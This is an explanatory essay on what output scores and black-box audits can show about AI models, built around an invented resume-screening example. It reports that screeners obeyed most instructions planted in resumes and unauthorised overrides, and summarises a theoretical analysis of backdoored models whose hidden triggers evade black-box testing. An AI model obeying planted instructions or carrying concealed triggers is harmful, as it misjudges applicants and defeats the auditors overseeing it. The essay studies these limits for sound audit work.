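# What output scores can and cannot show about black-box AI models

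## What are output scores, deployment inventories and black-box models?

Companies and public bodies that use artificial intelligence (AI) often account for it by measuring its answers and listing where they use it. An *output score* is a number that summarises a model's answers to a set of inputs, such as an accuracy rate, an error rate or the share of replies that contain abuse. A *deployment inventory* is a list of the AI systems that an organisation or government uses, with the purpose, owner and similar details for each. An inventory that the public can read is usually called a register.

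An organisation can produce output scores and deployment inventories without looking inside the AI. A *black-box model* is one that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. People who rent a model over the internet from its maker usually see it this way. They can describe a behaviour precisely without knowing its *internal reason*, meaning the computation inside the model that causes it. For example, they might find that a system rejects most applicants without a degree, but the internal reason would be whatever chain of calculations led it to reject a particular application.

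### An invented hiring example

A hypothetical employer receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys a screening system from a vendor. The vendor built the system on a large language model (a network that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text), which it rents from a third company. The system reads each application and returns "advance" or "reject". The employer's dashboard shows that the system agrees with human recruiters on 94% of applications and advances men and women at nearly the same rate. The employer's inventory lists the tool's purpose, the vendor's name and the manager responsible. A rejected applicant then asks the employer why the system rejected their application.

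What the system does, where the employer uses it and why it rejected this applicant are separate questions, and the dashboard bears on the first. Let f(x) be the system's verdict on application x and h(x) the recruiter's. The agreement score is the share of test applications for which f(x) = h(x). If recruiters had also read 1,000 of the applications, a score of 94% would mean 940 matching verdicts and 60 mismatches. The selection rates for women and men are the shares of each group's applications for which f(x) is "advance". These figures describe the system's behaviour, but the only information they use about the system is its verdicts, so any other procedure that gave the same verdicts on the same applications would also score 94%.

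The inventory lists where the employer uses the tool. It contains even less information about the applicant than the dashboard does, because its entries don't describe individual decisions.

So the applicant's question remains unanswered. Even if a recruiter had rejected the same application, the recruiter might have done so because of a missing licence, and the system because of a two-year gap in employment or the layout of the page. The near-equal selection rates don't answer the question either, because a system could favour women for some posts and men for others, and the two preferences would cancel out in the overall rate. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning.

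The example is probably close to ordinary practice. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeat an estimate that roughly 90% of employers now use AI tools to filter and rank candidates, which they qualify with "allegedly". They also suspect, though they lack reliable statistics, that many smaller companies and government agencies use off-the-shelf general-purpose language models for hiring.

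They object to judging models by their agreement with recruiters, because recruiters make mistakes and have biases. They instead build a test with known right answers. Starting from a real job description, they generate a resume that meets exactly the required qualifications, then make a stronger version by adding some preferred qualifications and a weaker one by removing some required ones. A sound screener should pick the stronger candidate of a pair every time. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did so in 96% of pairs, while many of the other models fell short of 95% in many cases. Given two equally qualified candidates and the option to abstain, the models often picked one anyway. This score is better than the one on the employer's dashboard because it measures whether the verdict was right, but it doesn't show whether the model reached that verdict for a good reason.

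Some tests don't let the model give even a stated reason for its answer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer each application with only "yes" or "no". It switched off reasoning in the models that normally reason in text before they answer. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications in the test for racial bias and 48,048 pairs in the test for gender bias. That is plenty of data for estimating how callback rates differ between groups, but none of the answers includes an explanation.

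A model's explanation of its answer is another output. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models as resume screeners and found that the models' justifications often did not match their verdicts. They checked whether the stated reasons fitted the resume and the rules in force, and they state explicitly that this does not establish whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation.

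### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The employer in the example bought a system, which is more than a model. The *model* is the trained network. The *system* is the product around it, with the prompts (instructions the vendor sends with each application), any filters, and the interface. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after screening 896 academic papers and reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface. They found that existing definitions were unclear about this boundary, and that definitions of "AI system" were about twice as common as definitions of "AI model". The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does separate the two. According to *Recital 97*,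 one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

The parts surrounding a model can change a system's behaviour a great deal. Roy and colleagues tested their screening system with override requests from users who lacked the necessary authority, and with instructions to the screener planted in resumes. With no explicit controls, the models complied with about 65% of the unauthorised requests and about 96% of the planted instructions. Clear permission rules, and prompts that separated resume text from instructions, could cut these rates to 1% and below 6% without any change to the networks, although the effect varied by model. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system, and the invented employer would be wrong to read a score that the model company publishes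 for its bare model as a score for the vendor's product.

Courts have also had to distinguish between a model and the application built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, were held criminally responsible for its obscene output. The court attributed the fault to the developers, not the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the obscene material.

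The AI Act assigns the companies roles, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out:

- A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.
- A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity.
- A *general-purpose AI model* can do a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different systems, as a large language model can.

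In the example, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the vendor is the provider of a system, and the employer is a deployer. The Act also calls the vendor a "downstream provider" because it builds on a model. Each role has different duties, and hiring is one of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk.

### Who can see what

How much anyone can find out about the rejection depends on their access to the model. The usual terms for describing access come from software testing, and Casper and colleagues extended them for AI audits. Understanding them requires three other definitions. A network's *weights* are the numbers set during training. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *token* is a word or word fragment that a language model handles as a unit.

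| Access | What it allows | Who has it in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and seeing outputs, and nothing more | The employer |
| Grey-box | A limited view of the inside as well, for example the probability that the model gave to each possible next token | The vendor, if the model company's service returns such probabilities |
| White-box | Inspecting and altering the weights and activations | The model company |
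| Outside-the-box | Information about how the maker built and runs the model, such as training data, code and internal test results | The model company, and anyone to whom it passes the information |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative. Outside-the-box access is separate from them, so an auditor could have a complete set of training records but no way to query the model.

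Even a partial view of a model, such as its token probabilities, gives evaluators more information than its answers alone. A model may answer "reject" for two applicants after giving that word a probability of 51% in one case and 99% in the other. A black-box observer who sees each verdict once cannot tell these cases apart. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that evaluators with token probabilities can estimate the spread of a model's answers directly instead of asking repeatedly. An employer with these probabilities would know that one rejection was close, but not what led the model to reject that applicant.

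*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to describe a firm that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, the prompts and the records of what the system did, but not the weights. (In Casper and colleagues' terms, these are deployment details, so they fall under outside-the-box access.) In the paper's hypothetical example, a financial adviser's rented AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and three parties investigate. The firm can trace the conversations and replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can test whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator with only the harmful outputs has to build a stand-in model and reason from that, with much less confidence in the result.

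The invented employer can learn less about the model than the table suggests, because it reaches the model only through the vendor's product. Casper and colleagues note that a user with black-box access cannot study input or output filters separately from the rest of a system. If the vendor used a keyword filter to discard some applications before the language model read them, the employer would see an ordinary "reject" for each of them.

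Black-box access is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for an informative audit because queries to the actual system give concrete evidence of how that system behaves. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs more. Outsiders depend on developers for access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* they often get only black-box access.

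### Two sources of opacity

Two separate obstacles keep the employer from learning the internal reason. A neural network's computation is hard to read, even for the people who trained it, and the model company keeps the network private. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* makes a similar distinction and adds a category for people who lack the technical training to follow an algorithm. An employer can fix a lack of training by hiring an expert, but the expert would still face the other two obstacles.

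Secrecy and complexity can each make a model a black box, and they can occur separately. A vendor might score applicants with a secret formula of ten weighted factors that anyone could follow once they saw it. Some companies publish the weights of large models, which users can then inspect but will struggle to interpret because there are billions of them. A rented language model is usually both secret and hard to interpret.

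How hard it is to read a network's inner workings remains in dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its research on the inner workings of networks in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. On the thread's front page, it has called it surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The team behind the thread long aimed to explain those mechanisms in full. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

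Cammarata is far more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

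Even if Cammarata is right, it isn't clear how much the employer gains. Knowing what most neurons respond to would not by itself explain why one application failed. Every method of this kind also needs white-box access, which the employer does not have, so progress on these methods helps those who hold the networks.

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold this information. According to *High-risk AI transparency?*, secrecy lets them keep a competitive advantage while limiting public scrutiny. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes AI companies becoming more restrictive about their data and model architectures as competition increases. A law or contract could give at least some people access to this information, but it could not make the model's computation easier to understand.

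Calls for "transparency" can confuse the two obstacles, because the word has two senses. It can mean seeing the weights, the training data and the vendor's prompts, or it can mean getting a description from the maker, such as a summary, a set of instructions or a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account of an answer that a separate method produces afterwards. A description is often easier to follow, and most applicants would find a page of plain prose more useful than a file of weights. But the maker chooses what goes into the description. If the vendor sends the rejected applicant a paragraph about skills and experience, neither the applicant nor the employer can check it against the model.

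## What does an output score measure, and how much testing does a rare failure need?

To produce the 94% on the employer's dashboard, somebody chose a set of applications, collected the system's verdicts, graded each one against a recruiter's verdict and averaged the grades. An error at any of these steps changes the score and usually can't be detected from the score alone.

### Choosing the inputs

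A score measures how a model did on the inputs tested, and it is evidence about other inputs only to the extent that they resemble those. Whether a test measures what its makers intend is a broader question, which researchers call *construct validity*. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks (published sets of test questions with a scoring rule) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 39% took at least some of their questions from easily available data, and only 17% drew any at random.

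Convenient test data can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a maths exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The invented employer would have a similar problem if it tested its system on last year's office jobs and then used it to hire nurses.

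Some benchmark questions also have wrong answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical patterns in models' responses to flag suspicious questions, and an expert then found 16 invalid ones that an earlier clean-up had missed. Some answer keys treated compounding depreciation as linear.

*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions. Experts then rechecked the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and the 20 that every model got right. They withheld 21 of these 40 from scoring, 2 for removal and 19 for revision. The 40 were the hardest and easiest questions for the models, so the result can't be used to estimate the error rate among the other 340. But mistakes of this kind can affect a purchase because they can change rankings. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit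 of database-query tasks in which correcting the questions and reference answers could change how the methods ranked.

### Collecting the answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Most safety tests ask each question only once or a few times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead drew 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%. One harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a request to count, so most answers may still have been harmless. But the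 two models had different risks even though their one-answer scores were the same.

Small changes in wording matter too. Phi-4, another of the models, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one paraphrase, the estimate was 19%. A test that used only the first wording would have made the model look almost perfectly safe on this subject.

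Software then has to find the answer in the model's text. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports that in its own testing, the software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest as wrong. When the testers varied the question format, the score changed largely because the software could read more or fewer of the answers.

### Grading the answers

Exact matching works when a question has one short right answer, and 81% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used it at least in part. For longer answers, a grader has to read and score each one. Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use a second language model instead.

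A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Both vary with the grader and the subject. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of models' respect for human rights, three model graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one of them by about 14 to 1 under one set of instructions. Another grader raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model graders were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

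A grading model can record a failure without affecting the score. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a review of 220 conversations, the grading model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It therefore filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores, because its designers had set it to respond only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

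If testers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct for its errors. Let r be the true failure rate. The grader flags a share of the real failures, and it also flags some acceptable answers by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

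Suppose a grader flags 2% of 10,000 answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected failure rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%, which is about 127 real failures. The grader caught 101 of them and raised 99 false alarms, so nearly half of its 200 flags were wrong.

False alarms inflate the measured failure rate more as failures become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about rule-breaking content online. If the true failure rate in the example fell to 0.1%, the same grader would still flag about 1.1% of answers, more than ten times the true rate.

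The correction needs answers that people have labelled, and a small set of these may leave it very uncertain. A specificity of 99% estimated from 200 acceptable answers has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the specificity by that amount changes the corrected rate from 1.3% to 0.4%, and raising it by the same amount changes the rate to 2.1%. In one comparison of seven model graders, Lee and colleagues found that a tester would get a more precise estimate by having people label the test answers directly than by using the human labels to calibrate any of the graders. On an easier benchmark, a calibrated model grader did better than direct labelling.

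The correction also fails when a grader flags nothing, as happened with the coffee brand's gate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the true rate cannot be recovered from an observed rate of zero.

Comparing two models is harder still, because a grader may be better at marking one of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two open models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect grader and 0 is a coin toss. A different correction,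 calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

### Averaging the grades

Averaging grades loses information even when every grade is correct. Suppose two versions of the hiring system each disagree with recruiters on 60 of 1,000 applications, so both score 94%. One hundred of the applicants have foreign degrees. The first version makes 6 of its errors on those 100 people. The second makes 50 of its errors on them, so it gets half of them wrong and only about 1% of everyone else.

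An average also doesn't show how bad each error is. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) distinguishes how often a failure happens, how severe it is and how likely somebody is to catch it before it does harm. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI tools measure only how often failures happen. An ordinary score would count an invented court case and a missed precedent as one error each, but a lawyer can look up the invented case and find that it doesn't exist, while the missed precedent leaves nothing in the document to look up.

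A score also needs a margin of error. If the employer's 1,000 applications were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 94% would extend about 1.5 percentage points either way. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails on a fraction e of inputs, and a tester draws m inputs independently from the population the system will receive in use. The chance that the system passes every test is (1 − e)^m, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − e)^m.

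| True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 tests | Chance in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | about 3 million |

In the last column, m is about 3/e, because a 95% chance of detection requires (1 − e)^m to fall to 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The same calculation gives the *rule of three*: after m tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/m. So 10,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the one in 100,000 that a tester might hope to establish.

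Even low failure rates matter when a model is heavily used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures, so a service with a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in 100,000 would average ten failures a day. It found that models with similar benchmark scores could differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that tests can miss failures because they use far fewer inputs than real use does, even when both sets of inputs come from the same population. It proposes extrapolating from a continuous measure of risk in a small test, which takes orders of magnitude fewer queries but relies on the trend continuing.

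The table's figures are optimistic because they assume a perfect grader. With the grader from the earlier example, 300,000 tests of a system that fails once in 100,000 would produce about 3 real failures and about 3,000 false alarms. Even after someone had read every flagged answer, there would be a roughly even chance that the grader had missed at least one of the three real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of automated grading at an education company, reports that when real failures are rare, false alarms far outnumber them even at a 1% false-alarm rate and overwhelm the people who review the flags.

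The tests also have to be independent. A tester who sends 100 prompts 100 times each gets 10,000 answers but tests only 100 different inputs. The answers reveal a lot about how the system's responses to those prompts vary, but very little about a failure that only other prompts trigger.

### When failures are rarer in testing than in use

The table's other assumption is that failures turn up as often in testing as in use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) examines what happens when this assumption doesn't hold. In this analysis, an unsafe model has a hidden switch that a *trigger* in the input turns on. Triggers occur in at most a share e of test inputs and at least a larger share d of deployment inputs. For example, a company might test a self-driving car with very little snow and then sell it to someone who drives in snow every day.

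The analysis makes strong assumptions about the outputs. The unsafe model's outputs are identical to a safe model's when the input has no trigger, and never coincide with them when it does. L is the gap in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester has to estimate the average harm in deployment by looking only at outputs, without any data from deployment.

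A *passive* tester draws m test inputs at random. Srivastava proves that, whatever method this tester uses, the average error for either the safe or the unsafe model will be at least

(d × L / 4) × (1 − e)^m

Suppose triggers occur in one in 100,000 test inputs and one in 10 deployment inputs. In the unsafe model they always cause the maximum harm (L = 1), and ordinary inputs cause none. The average harm in deployment is then 0.10 for the unsafe model and zero for the safe one. After 10,000 tests the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023, because about 90% of the time the tests contain no trigger and the two models produce identical records. An estimate of zero from such a record is correct for the safe model but too low by 0.10 for the unsafe one.

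An *adaptive* tester chooses each query in the light of earlier answers. To make this useless, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs as if at random, so that every new query has the same chance e of hitting one. The bound on the error becomes

(e × L / 4) × (1 − m × e)

With the same numbers it is only about 0.000002, because random scattering makes triggers as rare in deployment as in testing, so there is little harm to miss. This theorem shows that clever questioning doesn't help to find randomly scattered triggers, but it doesn't show that an adaptive tester would overlook a large risk. Srivastava uses cryptography to show that. Under standard assumptions, someone with a secret key could trigger the bad behaviour on every deployment input, while no tester with realistic computing power and without the key could tell the model from a safe one.

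These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave like this. On more ordinary questions, adaptive testing can help a lot. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, estimated how much better a hate-speech detector ranked comments about some groups than about others. They trained two stand-in models to fit the detector's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest, then queried the comments on which the two disagreed most. They needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, against 5,956 for a conventional sample balanced across groups. On a commercial model given biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. But they were measuring a difference between averages, which is much easier to find than a rare trigger because thousands of comments contribute to it.

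### Does the white-box tester win by looking inside?

Srivastava also gives a more hopeful result for white-box testers. They have a *probe*, a detector that uses the model's internal state to tell whether the hidden switch is on. The probe makes mistakes, and J (its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1) measures its quality, as it does for a grader. To estimate the average harm in deployment to within t, with a chance of at most η of missing by more, the theorem says it is enough to have

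(18 / (J² × t²)) × ln(12 / η)

samples from deployment, and as many from testing. The rarity of triggers in testing has dropped out of the formula. With a perfect probe, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of missing, the formula gives about 39,500 of each.

However, this tester has samples from deployment as well as the probe, and the black-box testers had neither. A black-box tester who had those samples and could grade the outputs could ignore triggers and average the harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, ln(2/η) / (2t²) samples would be enough, or 738 at the same settings. Deployment data alone therefore gets a tester past the passive limit, and this theorem gives no evidence of a further gain from looking inside. The comparison doesn't show that a probe makes matters worse, because both figures are sufficient rather than minimum sample sizes.

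The proof also seems to have a gap. Its correction of the harm estimates for the probe's mistakes is wrong unless the probe is perfect. Suppose triggers occur in 10% of inputs and always do the maximum harm, ordinary inputs do none, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. The true average harm is 0.10, but the paper's estimate approaches about 0.012 as the tester collects more samples. Even with a perfect probe, the method has a problem, because it estimates the harm of triggered inputs from the test samples, where triggers are rare. If one input in 100,000 contains a trigger, about two-thirds of batches of 39,500 test inputs would contain none.

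A probe could still be useful. It might take little compute to run on millions of real inputs whose outputs nobody has time to grade, or it might help identify the inputs that people should check first.

The work on rare answers gives better evidence of what internal access adds, because it compares methods on the same requests. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that is a thousand times more likely under the altered model counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires the model's weights, so the invented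 employer couldn't use it, and it depends on a model grader to recognise harm.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study much rarer events. They estimate the chance that a model's top choice is a particular token when that chance is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They break the event into a chain of less rare steps within the model's activations and multiply the chances, much as five steps with a one in 10 chance each give one in 100,000. So far they have done this on models with one to four layers. The competing methods have different biases, and some overestimate rare risks, which might suit a cautious safety audit but would also cause false alarms.

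### What scores do well

Scores are most useful for comparisons, because many of their faults affect both sides alike. Suppose the vendor updates the hiring system and agreement with recruiters falls from 94% to 92%. On two separate samples of 1,000 applications, that difference could easily be chance. If the employer runs both versions on the same 1,000 applications, it can look at the ones where they differ. Perhaps only the old version agreed with the recruiters on 30 of these, and only the new version on 10. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. If a model does the grading, the employer should also check that it grades both versions equally well, given what Fiedler found.

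The same fixed set of tests can reveal an unannounced change, such as when the model company alters the model behind the vendor's product. Zhang and colleagues recommend automated grading as a "regression floor", a check that catches some declines in quality but doesn't replace human review. The check itself can stop working, so the company in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* keeps a pool of severe cases that should always fail. It uses them to tell whether a check that reports no failures is still working.

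Scores are also useful for refuting claims of safety. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that a system never fails. If the vendor claims at most one failure in 1,000 and the employer finds five in 1,000 random tests, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a system that failed once in 1,000 times on average would produce five or more failures in only about 0.4% of such test runs.

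Supporting a claim takes more work, but it is possible for a modest claim. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats certification as a statistical test. It estimates the grader's error rates on a small sample with human labels and accounts for them in the decision, to limit the chance of wrongly certifying a model. An employer with a reliable grader and 10,000 random tests without a failure could fairly say that the system fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 applications of the kind it tested. To say fewer than 1 in 100,000, the employer would need about 290,000 more tests, also without a failure.

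## Can two models give the same outputs for different reasons?

Two models can have the same score because they agree on every input in the test, even if they would disagree on others. Two models can also agree on every possible input and still compute their answers differently. Testing more inputs can reveal disagreements, but no output score can distinguish models whose outputs never differ.

### Models that agree only on the test

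Suppose the invented employer is hiring accountants in 2026 and wants people with at least five years' experience. One screening model advances anyone with five or more years in accounting. Another uses graduation year, a stand-in for age, and advances anyone who graduated in 2021 or earlier. Everyone in the test set went into accounting straight after graduating and stayed there, so the two models agree on all of them and get the same score. They can disagree about people who started accounting later or spent time away from it.

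| Applicant | Graduated | Years in accounting | Experience model | Graduation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant since graduating | 2018 | 8 | Advance | Advance |
| Recent graduate | 2024 | 2 | Reject | Reject |
| Career changer, formerly a teacher | 2003 | 2 | Reject | Advance |
| Bookkeeper who took a degree later | 2024 | 8 | Advance | Reject |

A tester who suspected that the model was using graduation year could check with pairs of resumes that differed only in that year. This needs no access to the model's internals, but the tester has to think of graduation year first, and a resume contains many other possible stand-ins.

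If the vendor's training data resembled the test set, training couldn't distinguish between the two rules either, and which one the vendor ended up with might depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

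Underspecification is different from a fault in the training data. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they think are cancerous, a model that detects the ink will score well, and retraining it on the same images will probably produce the same fault. With underspecification, two models trained in the same way can have different faults.

One example is a standard model of an epidemic. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days for which a person is infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs of values therefore fit early case counts equally well. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak if people are infectious for ten days, and under 5% if they are infectious for two.

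D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in BERT, an early language model. They trained it five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. They then adapted each of the five versions 20 times, again with different seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's.

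The models differed much more in their use of gender stereotypes. The researchers measured how similar each model rated a sentence about an occupation, such as doctor, to the same sentence about a woman and about a man. The gap between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each occupation, at 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the model. This correlation had little to do with a model's accuracy, so a buyer could not have used accuracy scores to pick a model that relied less on stereotypes.

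Later work has found similar differences in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times with different random seeds. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. The version that scored best on the first set did worst on the second. The gaps in accuracy between ethnic groups also varied with the seed. A larger, more varied training set weakened the effect but did not remove it.

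Larger language models may make more consistent predictions across training seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions of larger models diverged and then became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. The models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. Even when two models make similar predictions, their internal computations may differ.

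### Models that agree on every input

Ordinary programs can give identical outputs for different reasons. One program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both give the same output for every n, so you can't tell from the outputs which program uses which method.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a pair of small neural networks like this in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. Each unit is either on or off and makes random errors. One network is *recurrent*, meaning that signals can loop back. It has four units, and each turns on if an odd number of the other three are on. The other is *feed-forward*, a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. An experimenter sets one unit as the input and reads an output two steps later.

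Each copy in the chain is correct 69.7% of the time. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578

In the recurrent network, the signal travels through all the other units and back. The four units are correct 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The effects of the other units' starting values cancel out, and the output matches the input with probability

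(1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) / 2 ≈ 0.578

where each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus 1. Any record of inputs and outputs from this experiment is therefore exactly as likely to come from one network as from the other.

He and colleagues use a quantity called the *information distance*, D*, to work out when an experiment can settle a claim about a network's mechanism. The claim here is that the units are integrated, which is true of the recurrent network and false of the chain. Among all the mechanisms that would make a claim false, some rival is the hardest to tell from the real one. D* is the average evidence per trial against that rival when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments as well as possible:

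D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ]

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ is a rival mechanism under which the claim is false, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on experiment a. Pₐ is the set of probabilities of that experiment's results under a given mechanism. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly the results support the real mechanism over the rival on average. It is zero if Pₐ is the same for both mechanisms.

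Suppose a method is sure to confirm a true claim eventually and has at most a chance α of asserting a false one. It needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average to confirm a true claim. If α is 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 would require at least 300 trials on average. D* is zero for the two networks, so a method with a 5% error limit would assert the claim about the recurrent network at most 5% of the time, however many trials it used, even though the claim is true of that network.

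Recording a single unit inside the network quickly shows which network it is. Even with a sensor that misreads 10% of the time, the evidence favours the right network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

The two networks match only when the experimenter reads the output after two steps, and their outputs could differ after another delay. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin for any one delay, but they don't prove that a single twin matches at every delay or that commercial models have such twins.

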